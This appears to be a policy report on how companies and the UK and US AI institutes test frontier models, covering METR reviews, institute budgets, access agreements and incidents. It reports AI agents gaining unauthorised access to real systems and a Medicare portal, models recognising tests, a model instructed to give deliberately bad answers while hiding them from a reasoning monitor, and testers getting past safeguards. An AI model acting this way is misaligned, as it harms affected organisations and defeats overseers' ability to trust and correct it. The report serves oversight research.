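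Testing a model's behaviour can also show that a safety report was wrong or is out of date, for example if testers repeatedly get answers to a kind of request that the company reported its safeguards block. But the testers still would not know whether the company had carried out the red-teaming it promised, because careful testers might have missed a dangerous answer and a safe model may have had hardly any testing. Nobody could have learned how OpenAI tested GPT-4o by using it. A whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the model's launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and Transformer cites the newspaper's report that the company rushed its internal tests through in a week.

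Good behaviour in a test can also be misleading, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### What inside access adds

Evaluators with access to a company's private material can compare it with the company's public statements. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that the companies used internally. METR published this pilot as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It later examined Anthropic's August risk report in more depth, and its reviews are the best available evidence of what inside access adds.

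The October review covered the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

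For that review, the METR team read Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, far more than METR had the month before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but outside evaluators could read it and publish their conclusions.

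METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated AI research.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with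 Anthropic's estimate, so checking only for false statements would not have revealed that the wording left out how close the estimate was to 2.

METR had inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. A government reading the assessment must therefore trust METR on most of the reasons for its conclusions.

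Outside review can also improve what a company publishes. METR (2026) examined non-public material behind Anthropic's previous risk report. In May, it published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match.

OpenAI followed with a similar scheme in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

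### Whether embedded evaluators can hold a company to its word

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators who would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. He cited the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered that METR, an outside evaluator, had too few staff and was too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

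Gyges was writing before METR published its autumn reviews. METR criticized Anthropic in those reviews, which is some evidence that these ties did not keep it quiet, though readers cannot know what it might have written without them. The objection about authority is stronger. Bank supervisors work for public bodies and have legal authority, whereas METR has access only as long as Anthropic allows it.

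### Incidents that only the company can see

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents that would have been very hard for an outsider to find. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

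Anthropic announced three of the incidents on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its tests. In August, while assembling files for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

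This is good evidence that Anthropic looked hard. It also shows that even sincere assurances from a company can be unreliable, since the fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months at a company that had all the transcripts. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another example, in which Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the protection against chemical and biological weapons provided by one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so a government that asked about this safeguard in the meantime would probably have got an honest but wrong answer.

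Counting disclosed incidents is also a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search.

Governments that run their own tests can find some incidents without relying on companies to report them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on August 4 the UK institute reported an incident from its own cybersecurity testing. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. But government tests don't show what happens in a company's own tests or on its internal systems.

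Australia had to rely on OpenAI to learn that in June 2026 one of the company's agents had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, at least two months later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The portal's operators might have found signs of the intrusion in their own logs, but they would have struggled to trace it to an OpenAI agent without the company's records.

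It is hard to show that OpenAI broke a promise by waiting to disclose the breach. The White House pledge to "work toward" sharing information about safety risks with governments had no deadline, and the Seoul commitments let companies decide how much detail was appropriate. With a fixed deadline, Australian officials could have shown that OpenAI was late, but only once they knew about the breach.

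## Budgets, staff and leadership of the UK and US institutes

A government needs its own testers to find dangerous behaviour in AI models without waiting for companies to report it. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to employ them. By late 2026 the British institute had about eight times the budget of the American one, which had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

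The UK institute grew out of Ian Hogarth's taskforce and took the name AI Safety Institute in November 2023. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body and a model for later ones in the United States, Japan, Canada and elsewhere. The Biden administration put the US institute inside NIST, which had only 28 AI positions in early 2024. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed an agreement for their institutes to work together on testing, standards and research.

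### How Britain hired a hundred technical staff

Hogarth's department had one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Eleven months later, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted over 30 technical researchers. DSIT's accounts for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026) reported more than 100 technical staff at the institute.

The AI Security Institute advertised research jobs directly and made them easier for outsiders to get than most civil service posts. According to its careers page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, whereas other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. The institute also says its interviewers do not expect answers in the rigid formats common in government recruitment.

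It also borrowed staff, as the taskforce had, and in May 2024 it agreed with its Canadian counterpart to set up staff exchanges. The same month it announced an office in San Francisco, where many of the researchers it wanted already lived. Hogarth wrote that the office would help it recruit on both sides of the Atlantic and work closely with the US government.

The institute could not match companies' pay but could offer recruits senior colleagues to work with. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, joined in October 2023 and became chief technology officer in May 2024. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, joined the research leadership.

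Security vetting limits what some of these recruits can do. Not every role needs clearance, but the middle level usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest at least ten. A researcher who moves from California to London could therefore start testing models long before becoming eligible for the most secret work.

Britain's experience suggests that a determined government could have fixed the 2023 staff shortage, but not in time for that summer's decisions. Even with the prime minister's support, hiring the first 30 researchers took about a year.

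### What Britain announced and what it allocated

Announced funding, annual allocations and actual spending are easy to confuse. Ministers may announce a sum without specifying when the institute will get it. An allocation is the institute's planned share of a department's budget for a particular year, and actual spending can be higher or lower.

| Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million (UK) | From 2023 | Announced for the taskforce |
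| £66 million (UK) | 2025/26 | Allocated |
| £60 million a year (UK) | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Allocated |
| £120 million extra (UK) | Not stated | Announced in October 2026 |
| $10 million a year (US) | Fiscal 2024 and 2025 | Received |
| Up to $10 million (US) | Fiscal 2026 | Approved by Congress |
| $20 million a year (US) | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Proposed in a House bill |

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's website still gave its funding as £66 million a year, but that was the allocation for the financial year that ended in March 2026. In October 2025, DSIT published plans to give the institute £60 million in each of the following four financial years, a cut of 9 percent before inflation (DSIT, 2025). DSIT said in a footnote that this would "maintain current operations". The UK government's press release, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, gave only the four-year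 total of £240 million, which made a small cut look like part of an increase.

The department also warned that its figures were a guide and might not match what it spent. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) found that the department as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year. This does not show that the institute underspent, because it received only a tiny part of the department's money, but it is a good reason not to treat an allocation as a record of spending.

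In October 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the UK institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) did not specify the period. If the government spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would add £40 million a year, giving the institute a total of £100 million a year. Over ten years, it would add £12 million a year.

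### Ten million dollars a year

The US institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. It may have less than that to spend, because the instructions that accompanied the budget law allow "up to $10,000,000" for the institute, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. But they require NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement.

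An agency does not get its money as soon as Congress approves it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation given on June 16, 2026, lists an executive branch review of NIST's fiscal 2026 spending plan among the steps in the budget process. The fiscal year had begun the previous October and had three and a half months left.

NIST's wider funding was uncertain for much of this period. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $325 million, more than a quarter. A House panel instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. The final law raised NIST's funding from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that had campaigned for more money.

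Congress increased NIST's total budget by $690 million in 2026, or about 60 percent, but spent the increase on other things. The agency's AI testing institute stayed at $10 million, about half of one percent of the total. A general shortage of money at NIST therefore cannot explain the institute's flat funding, though the threat of cuts may have made it harder to plan or recruit.

### Budget per technical employee

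The Associated Press estimated in November 2026 that the US institute's budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The ratio fits Britain's current allocation of £60 million, or about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. With the previous year's £66 million, it would be closer to one-ninth.

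The institute has more than 100 technical staff, so its £60 million comes to less than £600,000 (about $805,000) for each. This figure is not a salary, because the £60 million also has to pay for policy and operations staff, research contracts and grants.

At that rate, the US institute's $10 million would support 12 technical employees. It could employ more by spending less on everything else. NIST budgeted up to $155,700 for a new computer scientist in 2023, so suppose each technical employee costs $250,000, including benefits and office costs. The institute could then employ 40, but would have nothing left for computing, contracts or travel. With 25, it would have $3.75 million for all its other costs.

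Both budgets are small compared with what developers spend. According to Hogarth, companies were spending $100 million on a single training run in 2023, which equals ten years of the US institute's budget or about 15 months of the UK institute's. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new British laboratory working on biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The offer was worth more than three years of the UK institute's budget and about 27 years of the US institute's, although credits presumably cost a developer less than their list price.

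An institute can test models without matching these sums. The earlier estimate of $3.3 million for a very large programme of tests would be about 4 percent of the UK institute's budget and a third of the US institute's. That estimate excludes pay for the staff who design the tests and interpret the results.

### What the budgets leave out

The UK institute does much of its computing on machines that other budgets pay for, so its own budget of £60 million a year goes further. It has priority access to national computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion, 25 times that yearly budget. It shares those machines with other researchers, so the whole sum should not count as the institute's own resources.

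Some of the UK institute's research money comes from companies whose models it tests. OpenAI committed £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. Microsoft and others also contributed, bringing the total to more than £27 million for about 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money pays for research, not for tests of OpenAI's models, which limits the conflict of interest. But wanting such funding gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with developers.

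Secret work is harder to count. The UK institute works with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and the institute's interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. If the laboratory or GCHQ pays its own specialists to study a model, their salaries will not appear in the institute's budget. The US institute's budget would likewise exclude specialists paid by American intelligence agencies or the Energy Department's laboratories.

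NIST can also support the US institute with staff and equipment from the rest of its $55 million for AI. The eight-to-one ratio is therefore a much better guide to how much each government has given the body whose main job is testing frontier models than to how much each could do with all its experts and computers.

### New names and changed priorities

Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

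The taskforce had already worked on weapons and cyberattacks in 2023, so this was partly a new label for existing work, but critics saw a change of direction. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* cited the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, which AI Now considered a security risk in themselves.

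The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes a shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation as the administration loosened federal oversight of AI. The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, after President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his preferred term for AI.

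The two institutes moved apart less than their names suggest, because the US institute continued to evaluate advanced models for safety as well as capability. Its funding and leadership have probably affected its work more than either name change.

### Leadership

The Trump administration appointed a director of the US institute in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and his departure was confirmed on July 20. Since then, the head of NIST has also been acting director. The Associated Press reported that other people had also left but did not say how many.

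A small institute can suffer badly without a permanent director. A developer is less likely to share an unreleased model with officials who may be gone in a month, and a researcher with a better-paid offer from industry has little reason to join a team whose leadership is unsettled. The institute might also struggle to win a larger budget without a permanent director to argue for it.

In July 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to disband DSIT, the UK institute's parent department. Computer Weekly reported that members of the House of Lords asked for assurances that the institute would keep up its momentum. One of them, Lionel Tarassenko, warned that a new department would take 12 months to settle down, which he equated to three generations of frontier models.

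Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Both the UK and US institutes changed leaders and faced reorganisation, but the UK institute had a much larger staff to carry on the work, and its government promised it more money during the disruption.

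### The halt in publication and closer White House control

By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the US institute had suddenly stopped publishing safety reports on particular AI systems. The institute had not resumed publishing them by November. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

The halt in publication matters because outsiders have no other way to tell what the government has learned. An unpublished report can still help officials, and there are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as a working method for getting weapons advice from a model. But these reasons are stronger grounds for withholding parts of a report than for withholding a whole series.

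At about the same time, the White House was becoming more involved in running the institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute.

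A month later, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account supports the earlier report that control was shifting but does not confirm that the three officials had moved.

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the administration made its AI decisions. Supporters think the move could also give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. A warning about a dangerous model is not much use if it stalls in the Commerce Department, and a small office is more likely to get other agencies to cooperate if the president's advisers support it.

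Britain's experience lends this argument some support. The taskforce had the prime minister's backing from the start, and Leung later served as the prime minister's AI adviser while she was the institute's chief technology officer. The institute grew quickly under this arrangement, and its closeness to the prime minister did not stop it from publishing research.

The US record is less encouraging, at least on funding. The current administration had sought to cut NIST's budget by more than a quarter, and the US institute's budget was still $10 million a year in November, seven months after Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly became involved.

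Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy in the public's interest. The White House has promised American leadership in AI and may not welcome a report that a leading American model is unsafe. Testers who expect such a report to cause trouble may soften it without being asked.

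The halt in publication is consistent with this fear but does not prove it. The reports stopped after Kratsios and Cairncross had reportedly begun to help manage the institute, but the institute also lost two directors during that period, and either change could be the cause. The institute was not well protected before, either. The commerce secretary is also a presidential appointee, and an administration that can fire a director within days can influence the staff without moving them to another building.

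The critics have the stronger argument as long as the institute's reports remain unpublished. If the institute published its findings on a regular schedule, outsiders could at least look for signs of political pressure, such as a sudden change in tone or a missing model. Without published reports, the public has to trust the White House as well as the companies.

### Bills to put the US institute into law

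Congress could make the institute harder to close by establishing it in law. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but the institute would get the money only if Congress also approved it in a separate budget law.

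Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but worried that asking for it too soon might endanger the bill.

Other proposals were more generous. Tech Jack Solutions reported that the draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for three years. That would exceed the UK institute's current allocation. One section of a long bill from Rep. Lieu's office would also establish the institute in law. By August, OpenAI had joined the calls for more funding, much as Anthropic had lobbied for NIST in 2023.

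Legal status would not by itself restore the institute's independence. The president's advisers could still direct its staff, and it could still keep its reports private, unless Congress prohibited both in the law.

The UK institute has also lacked statutory powers. When asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to grant it any, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for DSIT that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. In that reply, the minister did not commit to giving the institute the power to demand access to frontier models, although Britain had by then spent two years building a team that could test them.

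## How the institutes get access to models and what they can test

The UK institute has no legal power to demand access to a closed model, so it can test one before release only if the developer agrees. The US institute started in the same position. Both have tested leading models on these terms since 2024, with developers deciding which version the testers got, how much of it they could see and how long they had to test it.

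### The first agreements

Britain had people who could test models before it had dependable access to them. By February 2024 its institute had begun testing models before their release, but Politico reported in late April that three of the four developers that had agreed to such tests at Bletchley had not yet allowed one.

In June the institute tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that the testers had only the shallowest access, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. The lack of a mention is weak evidence, but if the inference was right, the test could easily have missed a dangerous ability.

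The UK institute passed its results to its American counterpart. Their April agreement covered sharing access to models, according to the AI Security Institute. In August 2024 the US institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which allowed testing before and after a model's release.

The UK institute signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced another with Microsoft, covering tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards and work on society's resilience to AI. A list of subjects like this does not specify how early a developer must hand over a model, how long the testers may use it, or whether they get a version without safeguards.

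### The joint tests of late 2024

In autumn 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each for a limited period before its release. They examined both models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also tried to break Claude's safeguards.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how they tested Claude. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected the instructions and software, ran the full tests and wrote up their findings.

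Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. A program sent it a task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with a command, and the program ran it on an isolated virtual machine and put the output in its next message. In the US institute's cyber tests of o1, the model had ten attempts at each challenge and 100 messages per attempt to find a hidden piece of text.

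The results were modest. Claude solved 13 of the 40 public cyber challenges that the US institute used and o1 solved 18, while the best older model in each comparison solved 14. The standard error on a score out of 40 is about three challenges here, so Claude's result was indistinguishable from the older model's. The UK institute used 47 challenges and had developed 32 of them privately, so models were less likely to have seen their answers in training.

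In biology, Claude did worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice research questions, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences once the US testers gave it specialist software. A test without that software would not have shown this. The UK institute did not publish its own biology findings.

According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, both institutes got past the model's safeguards. Publicly known tricks worked in most of the US institute's test cases, and the UK institute found that it could "routinely" circumvent the safeguards. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's public release on October 22 and published them on November 19. They said their results did not indicate whether any model was safe or fit for release.

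OpenAI gave the institutes a faulty version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. Institute staff adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, found that some problems remained, and reran all the tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). On the UK institute's software engineering tasks, o1 still succeeded only 50 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best older model. It is unclear how much of that gap the faults caused.

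NIST's summary of the o1 tests, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also differs from the technical report on one result. The summary gives o1's success rate on the UK institute's "apprentice" cyber tasks as 36 percent, below the best older model's 46 percent. The technical report gives 46 percent for both models.

The institutes published their o1 findings 13 days after the model's release. OpenAI's safety report, the *o1 System Card* (2024), mentions the institutes' tests but leaves out the results.

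### Deeper access and its risks

By 2025 OpenAI was giving the UK institute much more access. That May, the institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, in work that was not tied to a single launch. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger, and switched off some protections so that the testers could probe others separately. The two teams met roughly weekly, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

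Developers did not all grant the same access. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The researchers could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's three models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. This matters because a model's reasoning may reveal that it behaved well only because it had recognised the test.

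Deeper access also carries risks. For its 2026 cyber tests, the UK institute gave agents live internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as "deliberately permissive". OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network it was meant to attack. The testers had specified which networks were in scope but had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and the institute identified this omission as a possible cause. The institute has since tightened security, but the incident gives developers a legitimate reason to ask, before removing a model's safeguards, how safely a government will handle it.

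### Testing GPT-6 Astra in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two days after concluding that the model met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The US government was among the first testers, according to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The UK institute tested whether people could still monitor Astra by reading its reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the institute's results.

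The institute first measured what Astra could do without writing down any reasoning. Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take a person under 4 minutes. The institute then gave the models rules about how to write their reasoning. Astra followed them in 93 percent of cases and Sol in 48 percent. Astra's reasoning was compressed but mostly understandable.

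The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute could not establish whether Astra would succeed, because it did not complete its tests of the model as an agent. It said the short testing time limited the depth of its analysis. The institute had also planned to rely on summaries of Astra's reasoning in its cyber tests, but in long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 percent of those summaries were missing from the service that testers used.

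OpenAI's own experiments showed that a model can make deliberate errors that are hard for outside testers to detect. OpenAI instructed Astra to give deliberately bad answers to questions about dangerous subjects and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI found no sign that Astra does this without instructions when it only knows about the monitor. If a future model did, a government could underestimate its abilities even with competent testing.

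The table lists the points at which a developer can limit a government's test.

| Stage | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Three developers had not allowed UK tests by April 2024 | Refuse or delay |
| Version | o1 arrived with faults | Supply an early or restricted version |
| Depth | UK testers could not read GPT-5's full reasoning | Withhold reasoning, weights or an unguarded version |
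| Time | The UK institute did not finish testing Astra as an agent | Hand the model over late, or release it on schedule anyway |
| Response | Anthropic released Claude after testers beat its safeguards | Release the model without fixing what testers found |
| Publication | OpenAI left the institutes' results out of its o1 report | Omit findings from its own documents |

Most of these limits may have innocent causes. Developers often finish a model only shortly before launch, so they may have only an early version to share, and testers who wait for the final version will have less time.

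### Models that need no consent

A government can download an open-weight model, retrain it and test it for as long as it likes. In October 2026, for example, the UK institute reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but retraining could undo it. An outsider could not run that experiment on a closed model without the developer's help.

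The US institute has used this freedom to evaluate Chinese models. Shortly before it stopped publishing such reports in 2026, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier.

UK AISI found a similar gap in cyber ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave models 70 short tasks and measured how far they could carry an attack in simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated attacks. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The evidence from the simulated attacks is weaker because there were fewer of them. Refusals barely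 hindered the testers, who tried again a few times when DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused a task.

A lag of a few months makes a considerable difference when abilities are growing this fast. The institute had estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 in four months and about 2.8 in seven. So if the best open model could handle tasks that take a skilled person an hour, the best closed model could handle tasks that take roughly two to three hours.

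A government that tested only open models in June 2026 would have missed more than this average implies. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. Officials would have had no test results of their own to support the international warnings that followed, and defenders would have had less time to prepare.

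They would also have learned nothing about the safeguards on the closed models, or about how those models behave when left to work on their own. For example, knowing that GLM-5.2 can write an attack would not help them judge whether OpenAI's filters would stop someone from using Astra to write one.

Testers can have to wait for a model's weights even when its developer releases them openly. The UK institute planned to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model, once its weights came out at the end of July 2026. About a week earlier, the UK and US institutes published a preliminary joint assessment, presumably using the developer's online service, and found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

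### How the test budget changes the result

Testers usually limit the number of tokens an agent can use before they stop it, even if it has not solved its task. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the private security firm Irregular, found that testers need to set high token limits to understand what recent models can do. The institute followed this with a broader study, *More compute, more capability*, that July.

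About 8 percent of the institute's cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. One task simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Low token budgets distort test results because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for security. The best models could reliably complete cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that take 14 hours when given 50 million.

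Newer models also gain more from a higher token limit, so testing at a low limit understates progress. Across models released over the previous year, the institute estimated that cyber ability grew about 60 percent faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month doubling time shortened in proportion, to about 2.9 months, the closed models' lead of four to seven months would mean they could complete tasks about 2.6 to 5.2 times as long as open models could.

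A bigger budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. On a set of health questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Cyberattacks are therefore one of the subjects where low-budget tests are most misleading. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) noted that underestimates from such tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model.

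Compute has therefore become a constraint again. The earlier estimate of testing costs in 2023 allowed 1 billion tokens for a full set of tests. By 2026, ten attempts at one simulated attack could use that many, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The institute estimated that one such attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten would cost about $850.

That is still cheap, but the cost rises quickly with the length of the task. Suppose an institute gives a model 100 tasks that would each take a person a week, with ten attempts at each, and every attempt uses 1 billion tokens. At the same price per token, this would cost $850,000. Testing twelve models a year this way would cost $10.2 million, slightly more than the US institute's annual budget and about an eighth of the UK institute's. Prices may fall, and a developer might waive them, but a closed model normally runs on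 the developer's computers before release, so even a well-funded tester may depend on the developer for enough computing time.

Long tests are also hard to fit into a short period of access. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra ran for 29 hours before it broke into a web browser, and experts then found that the browser version used in the test lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. An outside team with a few days could run many such tests at once, but would have little time to repeat them if it found such a mistake.

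### What government tests have changed

The clearest successes are cases where developers fixed the flaws that an institute found. In 2025 the US institute reported weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that an attacker could exploit by combining ordinary software bugs with ways of tricking the AI model. A demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the UK institute has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested. But safeguards against certain kinds of malicious request have improved, and experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past them in one model as in another released six months earlier.

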